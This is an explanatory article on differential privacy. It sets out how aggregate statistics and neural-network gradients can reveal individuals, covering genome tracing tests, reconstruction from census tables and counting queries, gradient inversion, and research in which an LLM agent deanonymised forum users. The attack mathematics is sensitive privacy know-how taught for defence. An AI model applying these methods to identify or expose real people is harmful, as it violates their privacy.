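# Differential privacy as a worst-case bound on identifying a record from aggregate statistics and gradients

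## Records, aggregate statistics and gradients

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about how an organisation computes results from personal data. It limits how much any published result can depend on one person's data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. The US Census Bureau used it to protect the 2020 census, and Google uses it to train models for its Android keyboard. The two uses are similar because training a neural network consists largely of averaging contributions from many people, much as a statistical office does when it compiles a table.

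A record is one person's data, such as a patient's row in a hospital database, or, in machine learning, one training example, such as a photograph with its label. An aggregate release is any published result computed from many records. In *Anonymization*, Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) count summary statistics, regression coefficients, trained neural networks and even artificial records sampled from such networks as aggregate data. They add that nobody seems to have defined aggregation formally, and that it would be hard to define, because anyone who can rebuild every record from a set of counts effectively has the records.

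In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues define a mechanism as a randomised algorithm that maps datasets to outputs. A mechanism might compute the share of people over six feet tall, add random noise and publish the result. An attacker is anyone who sees the output and tries to learn about a particular record. Attackers usually also have auxiliary information, which is anything they know from other sources, such as roughly when a colleague watched a few films.

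### Three things an attacker may want

Re-identification means putting a name back on a record from which it was removed. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney found the governor of Massachusetts in a medical insurance dataset by matching date of birth, sex and postal code against the voter register. Matching no longer requires structured data. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, stripped the direct identifiers from their profiles and gave the rest to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, for one to four dollars a profile. The researchers acknowledge that people who really want to stay anonymous would be harder to find. Re-identification starts from an individual record, so it can't be applied directly to an average.

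In membership inference, which statisticians often call tracing, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the dataset. Suppose a clinic publishes the average blood values of its patients with a particular diagnosis. An employer who has a job applicant's blood test could compare it with those averages to try to judge whether the applicant was one of the patients.

Membership inference can breach privacy even though the attacker has the record from the start, because membership in the clinic's list reveals a diagnosis that the blood test does not contain. In the original case, a 2008 study of genome statistics cited by Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026) in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, belonging to the group of patients meant having a particular medical condition. The records of an abortion clinic or a drug trial raise the same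 problem. Membership in other datasets may be harmless, as with a census that includes nearly everyone. Even then, Gaucher and colleagues argue, membership inference matters because it is the simplest meaningful attack and so a convenient warning of worse ones.

Reconstruction recovers all or part of a record's content. If a statistical office reports that two people live on a block and that their average age is 35, either of them can subtract their own age from 70 to learn the other's. Suppressing small groups does not prevent this kind of attack. Gadotti and colleagues describe a system that blocks any query about fewer than five people. An attacker can ask it how many residents own property, then repeat the query excluding men in one postal code who were born on 1 January 1984. If only one man fits that description, the attacker can tell from the difference between the two answers whether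 he owns property.

Published tables can allow the same kind of subtraction on a very large scale. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) searched for records consistent with 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. In 70% of inhabited census blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fitted, so an attacker could know the reconstruction was right without seeing any confidential data. The attack recovered records, with ages in 38 bands, from an internal file in which the bureau had already swapped some households between places. These individual records could still be used for re-identification. In the blocks with only one solution, the team inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours, with 95% accuracy.

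Dwork and colleagues do not count inferences from general facts about a population as attacks. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every known smoker, including those who took no part in the study. The insurer would have learned the same thing if any one participant had been left out. Finding such facts is the purpose of statistics, and the privacy question concerns only what a release reveals because a particular record was in it.

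### A batch gradient is a table of averages

A neural network computes its output from its input by means of a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The loss is a measure of how wrong the output is on a given example. The gradient of one example is a vector with one entry for each parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss on that example would change if that parameter rose slightly. Training takes a random batch of $B$ examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a small step against the average:

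$$\bar g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\bar g .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\ell$ for the loss, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the input and correct answer of example $i$, and $\eta$ for the step size.

A model with two parameters illustrates $\bar g$. It might predict a patient's days in hospital as 0.1 times age, plus 1 if the patient smokes. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for one patient is the error multiplied by that patient's data, which are age and smoking status (1 or 0).

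| Patient | Age | Smoker | Predicted days | Actual days | Gradient for age weight | Gradient for smoking weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 120 | 3 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 6 | 7 | −60 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 0.67 | 5.67 | 5 | 20 | 1 |

A hospital that publishes the average age and the share of smokers releases the bottom entries of the second and third columns, while one that shares its batch gradient releases the bottom entries of the last two. Both releases are averages over the same three people, with one number per person in each column. In both cases, the attacker wants to learn whether patient A was included and how old A was. If A is the only patient in the batch, dividing one gradient entry by the other gives A's age, since 120 divided by 3 is 40. Gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training examples from gradients, extends this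 idea to larger models and batches.

Gradients differ from ordinary averages in degree, and most of the differences favour the attacker. A large language model's gradient contains billions of averages, one for each parameter, while the batch may hold only a few dozen examples. Gadotti and colleagues report that membership inference from ordinary averages becomes easier as more averages are published and harder as the number of people grows. A single example's effect on a gradient also has no natural limit. One person among a thousand can change the share of smokers by at most a tenth of a percentage point, whereas an example on which the model is badly wrong can dominate the average gradient. Patient C contributed nothing to the gradient because the model predicted that patient perfectly.

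A finished model can give away sums over its training records even if nobody publishes a gradient. Dwork and colleagues make this point about logistic regression, a standard model for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose each person has public attributes $x_i$ and a secret bit $s_i$, say a diagnosis. Fitting the model by minimising the loss brings the summed gradient to zero:

$$\sum_i\big(\sigma(\theta\cdot x_i)-s_i\big)x_i=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_i s_i x_i=\sum_i\sigma(\theta\cdot x_i)\,x_i ,$$

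where $\sigma(\theta\cdot x_i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to a yes. An attacker who knows the public attributes and the published coefficients can compute everything on the right. The left side is a set of exact totals of the secret bits, one for each attribute, which is just what a table of diagnoses by age group or sex would contain.

### Who sees gradients

When a company trains a model on its own machines and keeps every intermediate result, no outsider sees a gradient. Federated learning, which Google introduced in 2016, instead trains a shared model on data that stays with its owners, called clients, which may be phones or whole institutions. In the simplest version, described in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), each client computes the average gradient over a batch of its own data and sends it to a server. The server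 averages the clients' gradients, updates the parameters and sends the new parameters back. The server therefore has each client's gradient before combining them, and a single phone's gradient may come from just a few messages.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google has limited what the server operator can see. In its earlier system, the server could read what phones uploaded, so Google added noise and secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol designed to show the server only the combined total. In the newer system, phones upload encrypted training data, which only programs listed in a public log can process, inside sealed server hardware. The operator sees the results those programs release but no individual gradients. Hospitals have also used federated training on medical records, and banks have used it on financial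 data. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes three US nuclear weapons laboratories that exchange only model weights but still treat them as something that can leak.

Averaging gradients over more examples does not reliably protect private information. *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that when all the examples in a batch share a sensitive attribute, a larger batch makes that attribute easier to infer. Averaging cancels out individual variation but preserves the signal the examples share.

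Anyone who obtains successive versions of a model is in a similar position to the server. Under the update rule above, subtracting the new parameters from the old and dividing by the step size gives the batch gradient exactly. Versions further apart differ by the sum of many steps, which makes individual gradients harder to isolate, but sometimes a single record accounts for the whole difference. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, studied one such case, in which a person asks a company to delete their data and it retrains the model without them. Their attacker has the parameters from before and after, plus public data from the same population. Multiplying the change in parameters by an estimate of the loss's curvature gives, up to scale, approximately the gradient of the deleted record. For linear regression this was enough to recover the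 record almost perfectly. The deletion request itself created this exposure, since membership inference against a single such model had done little better than guessing.

It is harder to say how much two public versions of a model reveal in less favourable conditions. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a model's weights before and after further training to select public web documents that could stand in for the unknown training data. On a news classification task, training on the selected documents gave 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random documents and 88% for the expert benchmark. This is good evidence that the weights carry information about the training set as a whole, but rather weak evidence that they carry information about any single record in it.

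### How to score an attack

Gaucher and colleagues describe membership inference as a test between two scenarios. The attacker receives either a record from the dataset or a fresh record from the same population, and answers "in" or "out". The true positive rate is the probability of answering "in" when the record was in the dataset, and the false positive rate is the probability of answering "in" when it was not. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate. Judging an attack requires both the true and false positive rates. An attacker who always answers "in" has a true positive rate of 100% but learns nothing, because the false positive rate is also 100%.

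Even a small false positive rate can make most of an attack's identifications wrong. Suppose a study includes 100 patients from a city of 100,000, and an attacker tests everyone in the city. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the attack flags 90 patients and about 5,000 other people, so a flag is right less than 2% of the time. With a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 0.01%, it flags 20 patients and about 10 other people. The second attack misses most of the patients, but it is far more dangerous to the ones it finds because its flags are right about two-thirds of the time.

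Overall accuracy can hide how much an attack reveals about particular people. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares an attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random on the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have the same overall accuracy, but the second is practically useless. Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in a real attack, which classifies an example as training data if the model's loss on it is low. The attack was 60% accurate against an image classifier, but only 48% accurate on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. Most attacks compute a score for each example and classify it as training data if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but also the true positive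 rate. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the full curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, or at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower.

Even a full curve describes only one attack, by someone with particular auxiliary information, but a data holder has to decide what to publish without knowing who will attack or what they will know. One older approach, k-anonymity, relies on guessing what an attacker might plausibly know and requires every record to match at least k − 1 others on those attributes. Gadotti and colleagues note that this protection often fails if the attacker knows one more attribute. Testing a release against the best available attack has a similar weakness, since the attack may fail only because it is a poor one. Carlini and colleagues' method succeeded ten times as often as earlier ones at low false positive rates,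 and they warned that algorithms that had resisted those earlier attacks might not resist theirs. A data holder therefore needs a way to bound how identifiable a record is before knowing who will attack.

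## How a published average can identify its members

In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed that one person can be picked out of DNA data pooled from many people. Until then, most geneticists and forensic scientists had assumed this was impossible. The researchers wanted to tell whether a suspect had contributed to the mixture of DNA that many people leave on a shared surface. Their method also works on the tables that medical studies publish, and it should work more easily there because a table has none of the measurement noise of a laboratory mixture.

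The method relies on markers, which are positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. A marker usually has two versions, A and B. Everyone carries two copies, one from each parent, so the share of A in one person is 0, ½ or 1. A study of a disease may publish the share of A among its patients at several hundred thousand markers. Each published share is the average of the patients' individual shares.

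### Many small shifts

Suppose A makes up 30% of the copies of some marker in the general population, and a study publishes the average frequency of A among 100 patients. One patient with two copies of A raises the expected average from 0.30 to 0.307. This shift is too small to detect at a single marker, because the average for 100 randomly chosen people typically differs from 0.30 by about 0.03.

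Homer and colleagues' test adds up such shifts over all the markers. The attacker needs the target's own genotype, the averages for the mixture and the averages for a reference population of similar ancestry. At marker $j$, let $Y_j$ be the share of A in the target, $M_j$ the share in the mixture and $P_j$ the share in the reference population. The attacker computes

$$D_j=|Y_j-P_j|-|Y_j-M_j| ,$$

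which is positive when the target is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. In the example, the expected value is 0.700 − 0.693 = 0.007. If the target is not in the mixture, the values of $D_j$ should scatter around zero, since the mixture and the reference population consist of the same kind of people. The attacker then averages $D_j$ over all $s$ markers and divides by the standard error of that average:

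$$T=\frac{\bar D}{\mathrm{SD}(D)/\sqrt{s}} .$$

The attack works because averaging over $s$ independent markers reduces chance variation by a factor of $\sqrt{s}$. If every marker resembled the one above, a group member's average shift would be about 0.003 (less than 0.007, because most people do not have two copies of A). Chance variation is about 0.03 at one marker but only about 0.00014 in an average over 50,000 independent markers, so the member's score would be about 20 standard errors above zero.

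The team tested this in the laboratory by mixing DNA from participants in HapMap, a public collection of genotypes, and measuring the eight mixtures on commercial chips. One mixture contained equal amounts of DNA from each of 41 people, and another contained equal amounts from each of 47. Two contained DNA from only two people, one of whom supplied 10% or 1% of the total. For the other four, the team diluted the DNA from the group of 41 or 47 with DNA from 184 other people, until each HapMap participant supplied about 1% or 0.1% of the total.

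The test found every HapMap participant in the six larger mixtures, with no false positives. In the two-person mixtures it also flagged close relatives of the people present, whose scores fell about midway between those of members and outsiders. When the team repeated the analysis with 50,000 markers instead of about 500,000, the scores of members and outsiders were just as far apart.

The smallest individual share of DNA the paper reports detecting is below 0.1% in the abstract but between 0.15% and 0.25% in the results section. In the most dilute mixture, 47 people together supplied 5% of the DNA, or about 0.11% each. That mixture contained only 231 people. The claim that the test works on groups of a thousand rests on simulations with the genotypes of 1,423 people, in which 50,000 markers were enough to detect someone who made up a thousandth of the group.

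### Markers per member

Homer and colleagues had no theory of when their test would fail. Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, derived one for an idealised study that publishes exact averages at $m$ independent markers for $N$ unrelated people. They replaced the distance measure with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the target's genotype is under the study's averages and under the population's. If B makes up a share $\hat p$ of the copies in a large study and $p$ in the population, a target with two copies of B has a ratio of about $\hat p^2/p^2$ at that marker. The attacker sums the logarithms of these ratios over all markers. When the attacker knows the population's averages, no other test detects more members at the same false positive rate.

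The total averages $+m/2N$ if the target is in the study and $-m/2N$ if not, with a variance of about $m/N$ in both cases. The two bell curves are therefore $m/N$ apart and have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m/N}$, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{m/N}$ standard deviations, and this distance alone determines the attacker's chances.

A member shifts the study's average at a marker by $(Y-p)/N$, where $p$ is now the population share of the version the study counts. The mean square of that shift over possible members is $p(1-p)/2N^2$, and the variance of the study's average due to chance is $p(1-p)/2N$. Dividing the first by the second gives $1/N$, whatever the value of $p$. Each independent marker therefore adds $1/N$ to the squared distance between the curves, and rare and common versions are about equally useful.

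To detect 80% of members with a false positive rate of 5%, the attacker needs the curves to be 1.645 + 0.842 ≈ 2.49 standard deviations apart, which requires $m/N$ to be 2.49², or about 6. To detect 99% of members with a false positive rate of one in a million, the attacker needs a distance of 4.75 + 2.33 = 7.08, and $m/N$ of about 50. With 50,000 independent markers, an attacker can therefore identify the members of a study of 1,000 people almost without error. In a study of about 8,000 people, the ratio is only about 6, which is much less useful for searching through a population, because at a false positive rate of 0.1% the attacker would detect only about 27% of the members.

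Larger genotyping chips do not help the attacker much beyond this point, because people inherit neighbouring markers together. Visscher and Hill estimate that the human genome contains only about 50,000 independent markers, so genetic studies with tens of thousands of participants get some protection from their size alone. Many entries of a batch gradient are also correlated, so an attacker can use less information than the number of entries suggests.

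In practice the attacker has to estimate the population's averages from a reference sample of some size $N^*$. This multiplies $m/N$ by $N^*/(N+N^*)$. A reference sample as large as the study halves the ratio, so the attacker needs twice as many markers to do equally well. Visscher and Hill simulated the attack with 50,000 markers and a false positive rate set at 5%:

| People in study | People in reference sample | Effective $m/N$ | Members detected |
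|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | unlimited | 50 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 25 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.5 | 69% |
| 10,000 | unlimited | 5 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.45 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 8% |

With a reference sample of 100 people and a study of 10,000, the attacker does hardly better than the 5% achieved by flagging people at random. Homer and colleagues' distance measure performs even worse with a small reference sample. When the study had 1,000 people and the reference sample had 100, it flagged 99% of the people who were not in the study. A small sample's averages tend to be further from the true values and so, on average, further from everyone's genotype. This makes outsiders look closer to the study than to the reference sample.

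A reference sample of the wrong ancestry causes a similar error, and in a large study even a slight mismatch in ancestry matters. But the attacker can sometimes use a close relative's DNA instead of the target's. The expected signal from a member's parent, child or sibling is half as strong as the member's own, which is still easy to detect when $m/N$ is large.

### Distorted averages

Visscher and Hill assume that the published averages are exact, but real ones may contain measurement error or noise that the publisher added on purpose. *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2015) presents an attack that works on any release that is at least roughly accurate, whatever the source of the error.

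Each of $n$ people in their model has $d$ yes-or-no attributes, with +1 for yes and −1 for no, so an average of 0 means that half the people have the attribute. The attacker sees the published averages $q_1,\dots,q_d$ and knows the target's attributes $y_1,\dots,y_d$. Instead of a reference sample, the attacker has the attributes $z_1,\dots,z_d$ of one other person from the same population. The attacker computes

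$$\text{score}=\sum_{j=1}^{d}y_jq_j-\sum_{j=1}^{d}z_jq_j$$

and answers "in" if the score exceeds $\sqrt{8d\ln(1/f)}$, where $f$ is the false positive rate that the attacker is willing to accept. The first sum measures how well the target matches the published averages, and the second how well an ordinary member of the population does.

The false positive rate stays below $f$ however the publisher computed the averages, even if they added noise. If the target was not in the dataset, the target and the reference person are two random draws from the same population, and neither influenced the release. Their sums therefore differ only by chance, and a total of $d$ independent chance differences rarely exceeds a few multiples of $\sqrt d$.

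Members score higher because a release can't be accurate without depending on the people in it. In their survey, Dwork and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment about a single attribute, coded +1 for people who have it and −1 for people who don't. Suppose all $n$ people have it, so the true average is 1. A published figure that is off by less than ½ must be above ½. If the people then switch from +1 to −1 one at a time, the published figure must end below −½, so it falls by more than 1 over $n$ steps, or by more than $1/n$ per step on average. Noise may change which steps matter most, but it can't make them all negligible while the figures stay roughly right. An error of ½ is very large on this scale, since it turns a true share of 50% into a published 75%.

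Over $d$ attributes, these small dependences give an average member a score of the order of $d/n$, while chance variation in the score is of the order of $\sqrt d$. The member stands out when $d/n$ is larger than $\sqrt d$, that is, when $d$ is larger than $n^2$. For a dataset of 100 people with exact averages spread evenly between −1 and 1, an average member reaches the threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate only at about 1.2 million attributes.

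Visscher and Hill's attacker needs far fewer because a large reference sample gives good estimates of the population's averages. Subtracting these estimates from the published figures leaves only what is peculiar to the study, which removes most of the chance variation. Their formula gives the same $n^2$ when the reference sample is one person, because the factor $N^*/(N+N^*)$ is then about $1/N$ and the effective ratio is about $m/N^2$.

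Dwork and colleagues also analyse an attacker between these extremes. If the published averages are off by at most $\alpha$ and the attacker has somewhat more than $1/\alpha^2$ reference people, about $\alpha^2n^2$ attributes are enough to identify a member. When the errors are as small as ordinary sampling error, $1/\sqrt n$, that is about $n$ attributes, the same as for exact averages.

The attacker is not guaranteed to identify every member. A publisher could compute the averages from a random subsample, and then nobody could trace the people left out. The basic theorem therefore guarantees only that the attack finds at least one member with high probability. The version with more reference people finds on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ members, which is about the size of the subsample needed to achieve the same accuracy. So any mechanism with an error of $\alpha$ exposes nearly as many people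 as publishing exact averages for such a subsample would. If the release depends on the data only through the true averages, as it does when the publisher adds noise to them, the basic attack can detect each member with high probability.

### What it costs to stop this attacker

The attack with more reference people works as long as the error $\alpha$ is below roughly $\sqrt d/n$. Differential privacy requires noise of about the same size, up to logarithmic factors. This match is surprising because differential privacy must hold for every dataset and protect against a much stronger attacker, who may know the whole dataset except for whether the target is in it. The attacker in *Robust Traceability* knows the target's data and that of a few strangers. A publisher must therefore give up nearly as much accuracy to stop this weaker attacker as to stop the strongest one.

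The result requires that the attributes be independent of one another and that the population's averages could fall almost anywhere in a wide range. If the publisher already knew the averages, it could publish them without looking at the data, and the release would be accurate and reveal nothing about anyone.

A less obvious exception arises if the publisher knows that each share in the population is either 25% or 75%, and publishes whichever is nearer to the share in the dataset. One person would almost never change the answer, so tracing would fail. Yet this mechanism is not differentially private, because one person can change the answer when the dataset's share is at the midpoint. Such datasets are very unlikely to occur, so the worst-case guarantee would be a poor measure here of how identifiable people are in a typical release.

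The noise needed to stop this attack matches the noise differential privacy requires when a study of $n$ people publishes between about $n$ and $n^2$ averages. If a study of 10,000 people publishes only ten exact averages, then $m/N$ is 0.001, and Visscher and Hill's test is barely better than guessing. The release still violates differential privacy, which never permits exact figures that depend on the data. Differential privacy therefore requires more noise for a short table than this attacker makes necessary, partly because other attackers may know more. For example, someone who knows every record but one can find the last by subtraction.

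### From membership to content

An attacker who tests for membership already has the target's record. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003, five years before Homer and colleagues' paper, that approximate counts can also reveal something the attacker does not know about nearly everyone in a dataset. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof.

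Suppose each of $n$ people has a secret bit, say 1 for a diagnosis and 0 for none, and an attacker knows enough about them to tell them apart. The attacker can ask how many people in any group have the diagnosis, and each answer may be off by up to $\alpha n$. Dinur and Nissim proved that an attacker who asks about all $2^n$ groups can recover all but at most $4\alpha n$ of the bits.

The attacker goes through every possible list of $n$ bits and picks any list that agrees with all the answers to within $\alpha n$. At least one such list exists, because the true one qualifies. The list that the attacker picks may contain two kinds of error:

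- Let $S$ be the people who have the diagnosis but whom the attacker's list marks as healthy. One of the questions was about exactly this group. The true count for it is $|S|$, and the count according to the attacker's list is 0. The published answer is within $\alpha n$ of both, so $|S|$ is at most $2\alpha n$.
- Let $R$ be the people who are healthy but whom the list marks as having the diagnosis. For this group the true count is 0 and the list's count is $|R|$, so $|R|$ is also at most $2\alpha n$.

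There are at most $4\alpha n$ errors in total, which proves the theorem. The attacker doesn't need to know who is in $S$ or $R$, because the questions covered every group, so any list with too many errors would have contradicted some answer. If each answer is off by up to 5% of the dataset, the attacker still recovers at least 80% of the bits.

Nobody can ask $2^n$ questions about a dataset of realistic size, since even 100 people form about $10^{30}$ groups. Dinur and Nissim therefore also gave an efficient attack, which needs only a small multiple of $n$ random questions but works only if the errors are well below $\sqrt n$ people. Dwork and colleagues describe a later variant in which 20,000 carefully chosen questions about a dataset of 10,000 people reveal more than 90% of the secret bits if no answer is off by more than seven people. An error of a few hundred people can be enough to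 defeat this attack when the number of questions is limited, although even an error of 500 does not protect a dataset of that size against unlimited questions.

Preventing reconstruction is a low standard. Cohen and colleagues point out that a publisher could answer every question from a random half of the dataset. The attacker would learn nothing about the other half and could expect to get at most about 75% of the bits right, but the people in the chosen half might lose all their privacy. The theorem also applies to membership. If the attacker has a public list of possible participants, each person's secret bit can record whether they took part.

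### Who holds the target's genome?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds and stores much of the country's genetic research. On 25 August 2008, four days before Homer and colleagues' paper was published, it removed the summary files of individual studies from the public part of its databases. NIH (2008) explained that it was now possible to detect an individual's profile within aggregate data. Researchers could still apply for access, and journals continued to print summary results. The Wellcome Trust, a British foundation that funds medical research, also tightened its rules.

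Ten years later, Green (2018) announced in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* that NIH would make most summary results public again. Green, who directed the agency's genome institute, wrote that NIH knew of no case of anyone using such results to match a person to a study, apart from the research that showed it was possible. The change took effect on 1 May 2019. Institutions can still restrict access to a study's results if they judge the study sensitive, for example because the participants come from an isolated population or have a rare or stigmatising condition.

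NIH made the change because it judged that open summary results would greatly benefit research and medical care, at little risk to most participants. NIH's *Genomic Summary Results (GSR) Update FAQs* (2019) stress that an attacker must already have the participant's genomic information. Few people have anyone else's genome, and those who do can already learn a lot from it about that person's health. Learning that the person was in a study adds comparatively little, although it may reveal a diagnosis that the genome does not.

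This argument is reasonable for most attackers in 2019. The lack of known cases adds some support, since many summary results stayed in print during the ten years of restrictions. But it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because someone who secretly matched a participant to a study would have no reason to report it.

Genomes are also becoming easier to obtain and to link to names. Thomas, Mackes and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets*, describe a case in which researchers used an anonymous study participant's genome to search for relatives on the genealogy site GEDmatch and worked out her surname. An attacker might therefore start with an unnamed genome and find out later whose it is. Visscher and Hill's analysis implies that a close relative's genome may also be enough for the attack.

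Bu, Wang and Tang (2021), in *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data*, challenge the argument more directly. A haplotype is a run of neighbouring variants that people usually inherit together. Only a few of the possible haplotypes occur in any stretch of the genome, and public databases list many of them. The published share of a variant must equal the combined share of all the haplotypes that contain it, which gives the attacker one linear equation per variant. If a variant occurs in only one known haplotype, its published share is the share of that haplotype. By solving these equations, the attacker can show that a rare haplotype is present in a study without first having anyone's genome. Bu and colleagues argue that a rare haplotype is almost enough to identify a person or a close relative. The attacker still needs some DNA information to connect the haplotype to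 a name.

NIH has not restored its earlier restrictions. In December 2025 it proposed requiring controlled access for many kinds of human data, including individual genomes, but gave genomic summary results as an example of data that typically should not need such controls (NIH, 2025).

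## The differential privacy guarantee and what it bounds

NIH based its rules on a judgement about who was likely to have a participant's genome. Differential privacy requires no such judgement because it limits how much a mechanism's output can depend on any one record. If the output would be almost the same without a given record, nobody can use it to learn much that depends on the record's inclusion, however much they already know.

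### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, required every possible output to be almost equally probable on any two neighbouring datasets. They called this property indistinguishability, and Michael Schroeder suggested the present name. In the same year Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006), in *Our Data, Ourselves*, added a small allowance, $\delta$, which gives the form in general use today. A mechanism $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

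$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta .$$

Changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its original value, plus $\delta$. The two datasets can swap places in the formula, so the same limit applies to decreases. When $\delta$ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

The set $E$ can stand for any consequence of the release. Suppose certain published results would lead an insurer to raise a person's premium, and these results have a 10% chance of appearing if the person stays out of the study. If the person joins, the chance is at most 11% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 27% when $\varepsilon$ is 1, and 99.97% when $\varepsilon$ is 8.

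All the probabilities come from the mechanism's randomness. The datasets are fixed, and the definition requires no assumption about the population they came from. Randomised response is a simple example, which social scientists have used since the 1960s to ask about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each person gives the true answer to a yes-or-no question with probability 75% and the opposite answer otherwise. Someone whose true answer is yes is therefore three times as likely to reply yes as someone whose true answer is no, so $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

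The allowance $\delta$ has to be very small. A mechanism that publishes the entire dataset with probability $\delta$, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon$ equal to zero. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in the journal version of *Calibrating Noise*, discuss a similar mechanism that publishes each record with a small probability. With 1,000 people and a probability of 0.001, each person runs little risk, but the mechanism exposes one person per run on average. They reject this mechanism because it sacrifices a few people at random, and recommend that $\delta$ be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

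Unlike $\delta$, $\varepsilon$ can't be negligible in a useful release. Replacing at most $n$ records turns any dataset of $n$ records into any other, and each replacement changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ were far below $1/n$, all datasets of that size would produce nearly the same outputs, and readers could learn almost nothing from them. Encryption can make leakage negligible because outsiders aren't meant to learn anything from the message, whereas a published statistic has to inform its readers, any of whom may be an attacker.

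The value of $\varepsilon$ also depends on which datasets count as neighbours. In the 2006 paper, neighbours differ by replacing one record with another, while in the journal version they differ by adding or removing one record. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so a mechanism with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 under the newer convention may have an $\varepsilon$ of 2 under the older one.

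### Four worst-case choices

The definition is demanding in four ways:

- The bound holds whatever the rest of the dataset contains. This includes datasets that hardly ever occur, such as one that lies exactly at the midpoint where a rounded statistic changes.
- It holds for every record that could differ. If the statistic is an average income, the bound has to cover a billionaire, even if everyone in the dataset is a teacher.
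- It holds for every set of outputs, so the attacker may use whatever test separates the two datasets best, including one that succeeds only on rare outputs.
- It holds for an attacker who lacks only one bit of information. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, describe this as a game in which the attacker knows both neighbouring datasets and all the mechanism's settings. A challenger secretly picks one of the two datasets, runs the mechanism on it and shows the attacker the output. The attacker has to work out which dataset the challenger used.

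Most real attackers are worse off in all four respects, so a release may reveal much less about a typical record than the bound allows. An attacker who knows 999 of the 1,000 records behind an average can subtract them, leaving only the last record and the noise. Visscher and Hill's attacker had to guess at the other participants' genomes, and the variation among those people helped to hide the target. The differential privacy bound doesn't rely on that protection, so it remains valid if someone leaks 999 of the records next year.

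### What an attacker can conclude

An attacker who wants to know whether the dataset was $D$ or $D'$ starts with some belief and updates it after seeing an output $o$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\Pr[D\mid o]}{\Pr[D'\mid o]}=\frac{\Pr[D]}{\Pr[D']}\times\frac{\Pr[M(D)=o]}{\Pr[M(D')=o]} .$$

Pure differential privacy limits the last fraction to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the attacker's odds can grow by at most that factor. The table gives the highest probability an attacker could assign to a target's membership after seeing the release.

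| Attacker's belief beforehand | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=4$ | $\varepsilon=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 36% | 97% |
| 50% | 52% | 73% | 98% | 99.97% |

An attacker who thought membership unlikely must still think so if $\varepsilon$ is 1, but could become almost certain if it is 8. The 97% in the table is the most the guarantee allows, and actual attackers may not reach it. NIST, the US standards agency, issued guidelines in 2025 to help organisations judge claims about differential privacy, such as a software vendor's promise that nobody can re-identify a person in a database. As the table shows, such a promise means little unless the vendor states $\varepsilon$.

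The bound on the odds also applies to attackers who do not know the other records, as long as they believe those records are unrelated to whether the target took part. Such an attacker averages over the datasets the other records might form. The ratio is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ for each dataset, so the same bound holds for the average.

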